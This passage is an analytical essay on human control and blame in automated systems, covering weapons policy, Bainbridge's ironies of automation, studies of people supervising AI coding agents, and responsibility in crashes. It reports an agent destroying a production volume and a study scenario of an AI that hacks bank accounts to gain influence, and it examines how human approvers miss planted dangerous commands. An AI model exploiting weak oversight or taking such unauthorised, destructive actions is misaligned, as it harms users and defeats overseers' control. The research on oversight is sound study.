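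Courts are not building up the decisions that would give "meaningful human control" a settled meaning, because armies keep their targeting records secret and victims rarely reach a court. Defenders of the phrase argue that the law is full of vague terms, and that "reasonable care" was also vague until courts had decided thousands of cases about it. But courts get those cases because injured people regularly sue careless drivers.

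A better reply is to write the details down. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have translated tracking and tracing into four properties for engineers to work towards. One is that designers should state explicitly where the system may operate, considering both moral and technical limits. Another is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. This would have ruled out holding an analyst with twenty seconds responsible for a strike.

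According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), a draft defence bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. It would also require the system to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. An inspector could check all of these requirements. Meeting them would not guarantee that people used the controls well, but the records would make it possible to find out whether they did.

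### Control lost in small steps

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who studied air-defence systems such as Patriot, argued in 2021 that the way militaries use these systems shapes what states regard as acceptable human control. Over several decades, militaries automated one function after another, usually for a good reason, such as missiles becoming too fast for people to track. Crews were left with less to do and less understanding of how the system reached its results. Operators and militaries got used to treating a minute spent checking a computer's result as an adequate role for a human, without any government having to decide that it was.

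In later work on military AI, Bode and colleagues describe the outcome as *distributed agency*, meaning that people and machines together produce decisions that neither makes alone. Suppose one engineer sets the score above which a person appears on a list of targets, and another decides that the screen will show the score but not the evidence behind it. A commander then sets a daily quota. By the time an analyst sees a name, these choices have determined most of what the analyst can know and how long the analyst has to think. The engineers and the commander may not have thought of their choices as decisions about human control. Bode and colleagues' view is close to Suchman and Weber's, that capacities belong to arrangements, but it also describes how the arrangements drift.

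A rule that applies only to "fully autonomous" weapons would not cover weapons in which AI performs only some of the functions. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark argues that giving AI more of a weapon's functions, even if not all of them, might reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level. Some weapons escape criticism simply because they are not fully autonomous.

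Supporters of meaningful human control can accept nearly all of this, since tracking and tracing already apply to designers as well as operators. They need a way to notice the drift. Retesting the software after every upgrade, as the US directive requires, will not show that the crew now has half as much time. Someone would also have to measure what the crew can still do, for example by counting how many planted errors they catch. Bode and Watts themselves keep the idea of meaningful control and add the conditions that operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choices.

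Suchman, as before, would extend control further, to the public's power over the decision to go to war.

### The law at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

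The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, so the experts will have to work out what meaningful human control requires without knowing whether any state will be obliged to provide it. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and, according to JURIST, repeated its call for binding rules to preserve meaningful human control.

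American policy is also changing. In early 2026 the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, or early September, with yearly reviews to follow. The Senate committee's bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out what that judgment involves, but Liang considered its chances uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

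The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that officials have approved its mission and want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo describes the mission as quickly building and sustaining affordable unmanned systems and winning "the cost exchange" with an enemy.

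According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the June memorandum, commanders at every level also remain personally accountable for meeting their obligations. By the standard of tracing, this is fair only if they can understand the weapons they use, which takes testing and training. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new directive shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise their own judgment (Gallego, 2026).

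## Whether a supervising person can control a highly automated system

Training will not help a commander, or anyone else in charge of a machine, if people cannot do the job. Many proposals for assigning responsibility rely on a supervisor. Tesla said that its customers were always in control, Nyholm holds the person supervising a car responsible for how it drives, and a common remedy for reckless coding agents is to have a person approve their commands. These arrangements are fair only if the supervisor can notice a mistake, understand it and stop it in time. Psychologists have doubted since the 1980s that people can do this reliably when a machine seldom fails. Anthropic, which sells AI agents, says supervision can work if people stop trying to approve every step.

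### Bainbridge's ironies

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, some managers, designers and regulators wanted to prevent human error by removing operators. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who tries this still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. The paper covers industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, aircraft.

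Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, overcorrects and makes it oscillate. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may now control the process like a novice. If it starts to oscillate, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they are handling it badly. They also need more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong when they take over.

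Operators' knowledge also fades. To invent a response to an unfamiliar fault, they need to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. Programmers may now be in a similar position. One person interviewed for a 2026 study of AI users said that "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

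Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to find out what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has very little information to act on. A driver at Level 3 of driving automation has the same problem, because they may have been reading when the car signals them to take over.

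People can't watch a system continuously for long, though it would help if they could. Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies by Norman Mackworth and others, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The test driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had to keep this kind of watch. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

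Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to tell which of its decisions are wrong. The computer may also consider more factors, more quickly, than anyone can follow. Bainbridge concluded that the person monitoring the computer "has been given an impossible task".

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so Bainbridge's objection is too strong as a general claim. A driver who could not have planned the route can still see that the satnav is directing them into a river. Supervisors may also have information that the machine lacks. The PocketOS user might have recognised the production volume if the agent had asked about it in plain words. The objection is strongest when the machine is both faster than the person and has better information.

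### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge offered remedies for each of these problems and was frank about their limits.

| Problem | Remedy | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual skill fades | Run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator | Only an accurate simulator can teach fast reactions |
| Knowledge fades | Practise general strategies for finding faults | Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of |
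| The operator has no current picture of the process | Shut down automatically, or rehearse responses that buy time | An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, and some failures take only seconds |
| Attention lapses | Add alarms, and alarms that warn when other alarms fail | Too many flashing lights confuse people |
| The computer's decisions are too hard to follow | Make it decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow | This may be less efficient |

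She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She held that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The remedies are expensive, and a company that automates to save on labour may not want to pay for them. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. Strauch had worked at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. In a 2017 tribute, also called *Ironies of Automation*, he judged that the problems she raised were still unresolved. He also cited an early experiment by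 Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one.

### Automation bias in the laboratory

Bainbridge's operators miss things because little happens or because they are out of practice. Automation bias can also affect people who are busy and have all the information they need in front of them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested it by giving students a simulated flying task that required them to watch instruments and respond to events. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments for them and was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. The students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when fully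 reliable instruments contradicted them.

Both groups had the instruments, so the difference came from how people used them. But the comparison covered only events on which the aid failed, so it does not show whether an aid that is usually right does more good than harm. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal paper, describes a randomised crossover trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The patients would still have been better off if the AI had prevented many more errors than it caused. But the figure does show that the clinicians were poor at catching the AI's mistakes, which is a supervisor's job.

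### Feeling in control

Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) used an effect called intentional binding to study whether supervisors notice when they are losing control. People usually judge the time between their own deliberate action and its effect to be shorter than it really was. Psychologists use the size of this error as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens.

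Participants supervised a simulated aircraft with autopilot settings that ranged from choosing and carrying out the manoeuvres themselves to leaving both to the autopilot. They rated how much control they felt they had and estimated the time between an action and its outcome, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel they caused the outcome. As the autopilot did more, this shortening weakened and people rated their control lower. Their sense of agency therefore matched their real role fairly well. A weaker sense of agency is useful if it leads people to ask for more control, but it could also make them feel that the outcome is no longer their concern.

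People working with an AI agent may not notice the change. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Anthropic's coding agent to study a policy and recommend whether to continue it. The policy was a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). The analysts had to decide, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, both of which were defensible. For each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts.

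The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

The analysts had not necessarily made mistakes, since either option was reasonable and the agent argued honestly for the one it favoured. It may have persuaded them as a good colleague often does. But a company that used their signatures as evidence that a person had made the decisions would be misled. Berberian's participants could easily tell whether they or the autopilot had chosen a manoeuvre, but the analysts discussed each choice with the agent and wrote the recommendation themselves, so the decision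 understandably felt like theirs. A supervisor's sincere claim to have made a decision is therefore weak evidence about who or what determined it.

### From approving to interrupting

The best evidence on how people supervise AI agents in ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which can observe people using its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain the increase, because it was steady across model releases. Users were probably also learning to trust the agent with larger tasks.

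New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of stretches of the agent's work, compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. It concludes that governments should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require approval of every action.

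This is a reasonable account of what experienced users are trying to do, but the interruption rate cannot show whether they succeed. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not count the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt. At PocketOS, there were at most nine seconds in which to intervene, so only someone who was already watching could have done so.

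Anthropic also concludes that an agent's autonomy in real use is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and Suchman and Weber would agree. The same model had more autonomy with an experienced user than with a new one, and a company could reduce that autonomy by changing the default settings.

### Approving commands one at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic tested whether people were checking the requests by paying 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

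The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They rejected about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automatic check, a second AI system that blocks risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers rejected six of the 116 that it let through.

These results count against relying on approval as a safeguard, though they may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, while someone whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully. The tests could also understate the problem, because every session contained a dangerous command, and in real work such commands may be so rare that people stop expecting them. Anthropic was announcing the automatic check as a new default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval worked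 badly. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors, and it fits what Bainbridge wrote about watching for rare events.

The automatic check resembles one of Bainbridge's alarms, and users who rely on it may stop watching for the commands it misses. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice makes sense if people do a few careful reviews a day, but not if they are asked to click "approve" hundreds of times.

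### Reviewing finished work

Many users leave the agent alone and check the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake. People readily noticed the mistakes that made the automatic tests fail. Other mistakes were silent, meaning the code passed the tests but broke a stated requirement. In one task, the agent's program for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds.

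Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes for which there was a result, or 39 per cent. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory tests, but what they did was often too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own work. To find the mistake about refunds, for example, they could have entered a charge and an equal refund and checked whether the balance was zero. In five cases people ran a test that exposed the mistake and still did not recognise it.

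People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a silent mistake. When they had missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. The time they spent was a better guide, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

A better display may not be enough to make a supervisor's judgements more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a new interface for checking a web-browsing agent's answers, which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Across these studies, people who accepted a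 wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

In ordinary work there is also much more to check. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's October study of its own workforce. Employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, and reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half the working week. People who need nearly eleven minutes to catch a mistake in one short function can't check everything several agents produce that carefully.

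### Where supervision helped

After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent mistakes that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks, but the finding suggests that people can learn to supervise if someone tells them what they missed. Many reviewers seldom get such feedback.

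The improvement may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. One success may be enough to make people relax, though the second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak.

Skill also mattered. The advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent mistakes and the beginners 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of those led by people with expert knowledge of the task ended in verified success, compared with 4 per cent of those led by novices. An AI model judged both expertise and outcomes from the same transcripts,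 so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. With that reservation, both results support Bainbridge's claim that supervisors need expertise that automation may stop them from practising.

People also seem to supervise better when they are deciding what to do than when they are checking how the agent does it. Claude Code users rejected only 3 per cent of requests to run a command but 39 per cent of plans presented for approval. Some of these rejections may have reflected a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. But users can judge a plan against their own goals, which they know better than the agent does, while many of them cannot judge the technical details of a command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers already do much of their supervision early, by setting limits in advance and planning the work with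 the agent.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But when the people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to do better than either. As AI models improve, a person's judgement will add something on fewer tasks, so companies should choose those tasks carefully instead of adding a person everywhere.

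### Green's argument against oversight rules

Laws that require human supervision may do harm if that supervision often fails. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look legitimate.

Suppose a welfare office buys software that scores claims for fraud and is often wrong. When critics object, the office answers that a caseworker makes every final decision. But the caseworker has forty files to review that day and mostly follows the score. The office can now keep software it might otherwise have had to withdraw, and when a family wrongly loses its benefits, both the office and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

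Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would require the office to justify using the software at all and to produce evidence that caseworkers can catch its mistakes before relying on them to do so. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This still allows human reviewers, and a feedback programme like the one in Dissanayake's experiment could be part of the evidence for them.

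People may also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Megan Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. This made their decisions worse if the tool's judgment was better than theirs, but they were right to disregard it if its judgment was worse. A rule that only requires a human to have the last word doesn't distinguish between these cases.

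Green's argument is strongest where an agency uses oversight as a reason not to fix the software. It is weaker where the software would stay in use with or without a reviewer, because even a reviewer who catches one error in seven prevents some harm. The agency should still not describe that reviewer as a reliable safeguard.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, overrule it when necessary and switch it off. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to do it. These duties were originally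 due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* gives late 2027 as the expected start.

"High-risk" covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It would generally not cover an ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS, however much damage the agent could do.

The Act addresses part of Green's objection, because a company would not comply if its overseer had no time or authority. The provision on automation bias is less convincing. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces, but people can know about a weakness and still give in to it. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants in advance that the automatic tests covered only basic functions, and some still treated a pass as proof that the code was right.

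*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions that a company could ask about its own system, including whether it shows a recruiter several possible outputs instead of a single prediction, and whether the recruiter can correct a ranking in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones. Good answers would make effective oversight more likely, but a company could give them without knowing how many bad rankings its recruiters catch.

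### What would settle the dispute

Bainbridge's successors and the companies that sell agents disagree partly about measurable facts. The most useful figure would be the share of serious errors that supervisors catch under their usual workload and deadlines, after months in the job. Laboratory sessions with strangers' code are a poor substitute.

One way to measure how many errors a supervisor catches is to plant some. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airport security has partly solved this problem. Some X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to a picture of a passenger's bag, then immediately display a message that it was a test. The airport learns how many weapons its screeners catch, and the screeners get feedback. A software company could similarly plant commands among an agent's requests,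 as long as it made sure that none of them could run.

The test would also have to count how often people reject good work, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. It should compare a person working alongside an automatic check with the automatic check alone, to measure how many more errors are caught with the person. In Anthropic's experiment that number was six out of 1,053. If experienced engineers working on their own systems did as badly, approving individual commands would be hard to defend as a form of control. If they caught most of what the automatic check missed, Bainbridge's pessimism would look exaggerated, at least for software.

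The results would probably differ from job to job. A person might be good at rejecting bad plans, mediocre at reviewing code and nearly useless at approving the two-hundredth command of the day. A company could use the results to decide which of these jobs it could fairly ask someone to do. But even a good average would not be enough to judge whether a particular supervisor was careless, because that also depends on how much time they had and what they could see.

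## Whom people blame when a person and a machine act together

After an accident, people usually decide who was careless long before anyone has worked out how much time a supervisor had or what the screen showed. One common fear is that no one will be blamed, because everyone involved can say that the system did it. Danaher's retribution gap is a version of this fear, which comes mostly from philosophers thinking about future machines. Others, mostly people who have studied real accidents, fear that the nearest person will be blamed, however little that person controlled.

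### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone crushes in a collision to protect the passengers. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the operator of an automated system can play a similar role by taking the moral and legal blame when the system fails. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology rather than people, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

One of her two main cases is the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so more cooling water drained away. Backup pipes should have replaced this water, but someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level they needed and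 had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Managers had ignored trouble with the clogged filters for weeks and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners, which were human failures too. But as Elish points out, people who say "human error" generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's.

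Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the controls were designed in a way that kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and it started again when lowering the nose made them valid.

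American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the French investigators. CNN's report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, while an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So if the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

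Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. It displayed an error that suggested it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. The technicians also could not have seen that anything was wrong. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public quickly and they clearly had a chance to act.

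Two accidents chosen as illustrations cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. Flight 447 is also a mixed example. By Elish's own account, the pilots at first had the time and knowledge to recover, so they probably deserved some of the blame. An operator is a moral crumple zone if people blame them more than their control and knowledge justify, but newspaper headlines are evidence only of how much people blame them.

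### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to monitor the system and take over if necessary.

The car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The software classified her as a vehicle, then as several other things, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that it could not stop or swerve in time, but it alerted Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before the impact, as Streetsblog SF (2019) reports. Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car.

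Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. A county prosecutor later cleared Uber of criminal liability. The company settled quickly with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

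The 0.2-second warning is weaker evidence of a moral crumple zone than it seems, because Vasquez was testing unfinished software and was supposed to watch the road without waiting for a signal. A driver using a Level 3 feature, by contrast, may look away until the car signals. The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* notes that Vasquez had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. It gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing causes.

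Vasquez was careless, but so was Uber. It had given her a job that people are known to do badly and had switched off a safeguard that did not depend on her attention. Prosecutors charged her but none of the people who made those decisions, and that omission was more unfair than the charge against her.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

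In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about three quarters of the combined award, although the jury found it only a third responsible.

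Tesla's 33 per cent is hard to interpret as blame. The plaintiffs' case at trial rested entirely on strict liability, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group that filed a brief on Tesla's side. Even a careful company can lose such a case. The $200 million in punitive damages is a better sign of what the jurors thought of Tesla's conduct, because Florida law allows such damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the jurors had no proper basis for that award, since Tesla had met industry standards and warned drivers to pay attention, and the driver was mainly at fault.

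CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that Tesla also argued Autopilot played no part in the crash because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode it. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict, listed the appeal as pending that summer.

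Jurors could divide the blame partly because they had seen evidence from inside the company. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside expert later retrieved it. When a company holds the records and the driver has admitted to looking for a phone, the driver is much easier to blame than the company.

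Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the company's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer work with juries. The Tempe and Miami cases are hard to compare as evidence of a change in public attitudes, because the legal proceedings were of different kinds. A prosecutor chooses whom to charge and has to prove a crime, while the jury in Miami had to divide responsibility into percentages. Uber paid Herzberg's family without a trial, so no jury assigned it a percentage. The drivers' situations also differed, since McGee was using his own car and Vasquez was doing a job that Uber had designed.

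### When both drivers make a mistake

Experiments can hold the facts of a crash constant and change only who was driving. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies in which people read about a car that kills a pedestrian. Most stories had a main driver and a standby driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death. For the machine, they rated either the car or its maker.

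In some stories only the standby driver made a mistake, by swerving a car that was safely on course. Participants put the blame on whoever had swerved, by a margin of 64 points in the first study, and it made little difference whether that was a person or a machine. In other stories both were at fault, because the main driver stayed on a fatal course and the standby driver did nothing. Here participants blamed the person more in all five studies, but by very different amounts:

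| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the person, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of cars with two drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same kind of crash, compared with cars that have one driver | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Crashes where the choice was between killing one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

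The fifth study is the best guide to what Americans in general think, and it found the smallest difference, 2.6 points. That difference shows which way people lean, but it is unlikely to decide a lawsuit.

In the first study, the main driver's blame averaged 68 points when both drivers were machines. It fell to 57 when the standby driver was a person, although the main driver was still a machine and did the same thing. This is roughly what Elish would expect from adding a human supervisor.

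Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both the driver and the car had made a mistake. The Benavides jury assigned more of the responsibility to the driver but still found the carmaker liable for $243 million. One verdict cannot refute a prediction about juries in general, but it suggests that people who have heard the evidence at a trial may judge a company differently from people who have read a paragraph about a crash.

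### Swapping the person and the AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which a user tells an AI agent to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. In the first study, 50 people from Britain and the United States rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45, a medium to large difference (a standardised effect of 0.66).

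The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 points for blame and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would bring it influence. Its blame was practically unchanged at 73, which suggests that people don't simply blame a machine in proportion to its autonomy.

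The third study, with another 160 people, reversed the roles so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Comparing its results with the second study's shows how much blame a person and an AI receive for the same conduct:

| What the person or AI did | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked them as instructed | 87 | 47 |
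| Told the other to make money, without saying how | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack them in order to make money | 94 | 74 |

In every row, participants blamed the person at least 20 points more. But when an AI chose to hack after a user had innocently asked for money, they blamed the AI more than the user. Someone could cite this research to show that people blame AI more than humans or that they blame it less, and either claim would be true of some comparison in the table.

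How much participants blamed the user also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI much as before. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28 points, although the user had done nothing differently. A company or a user could take advantage of this by describing the product as a chain of separate parts.

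### A human teamed with an AI

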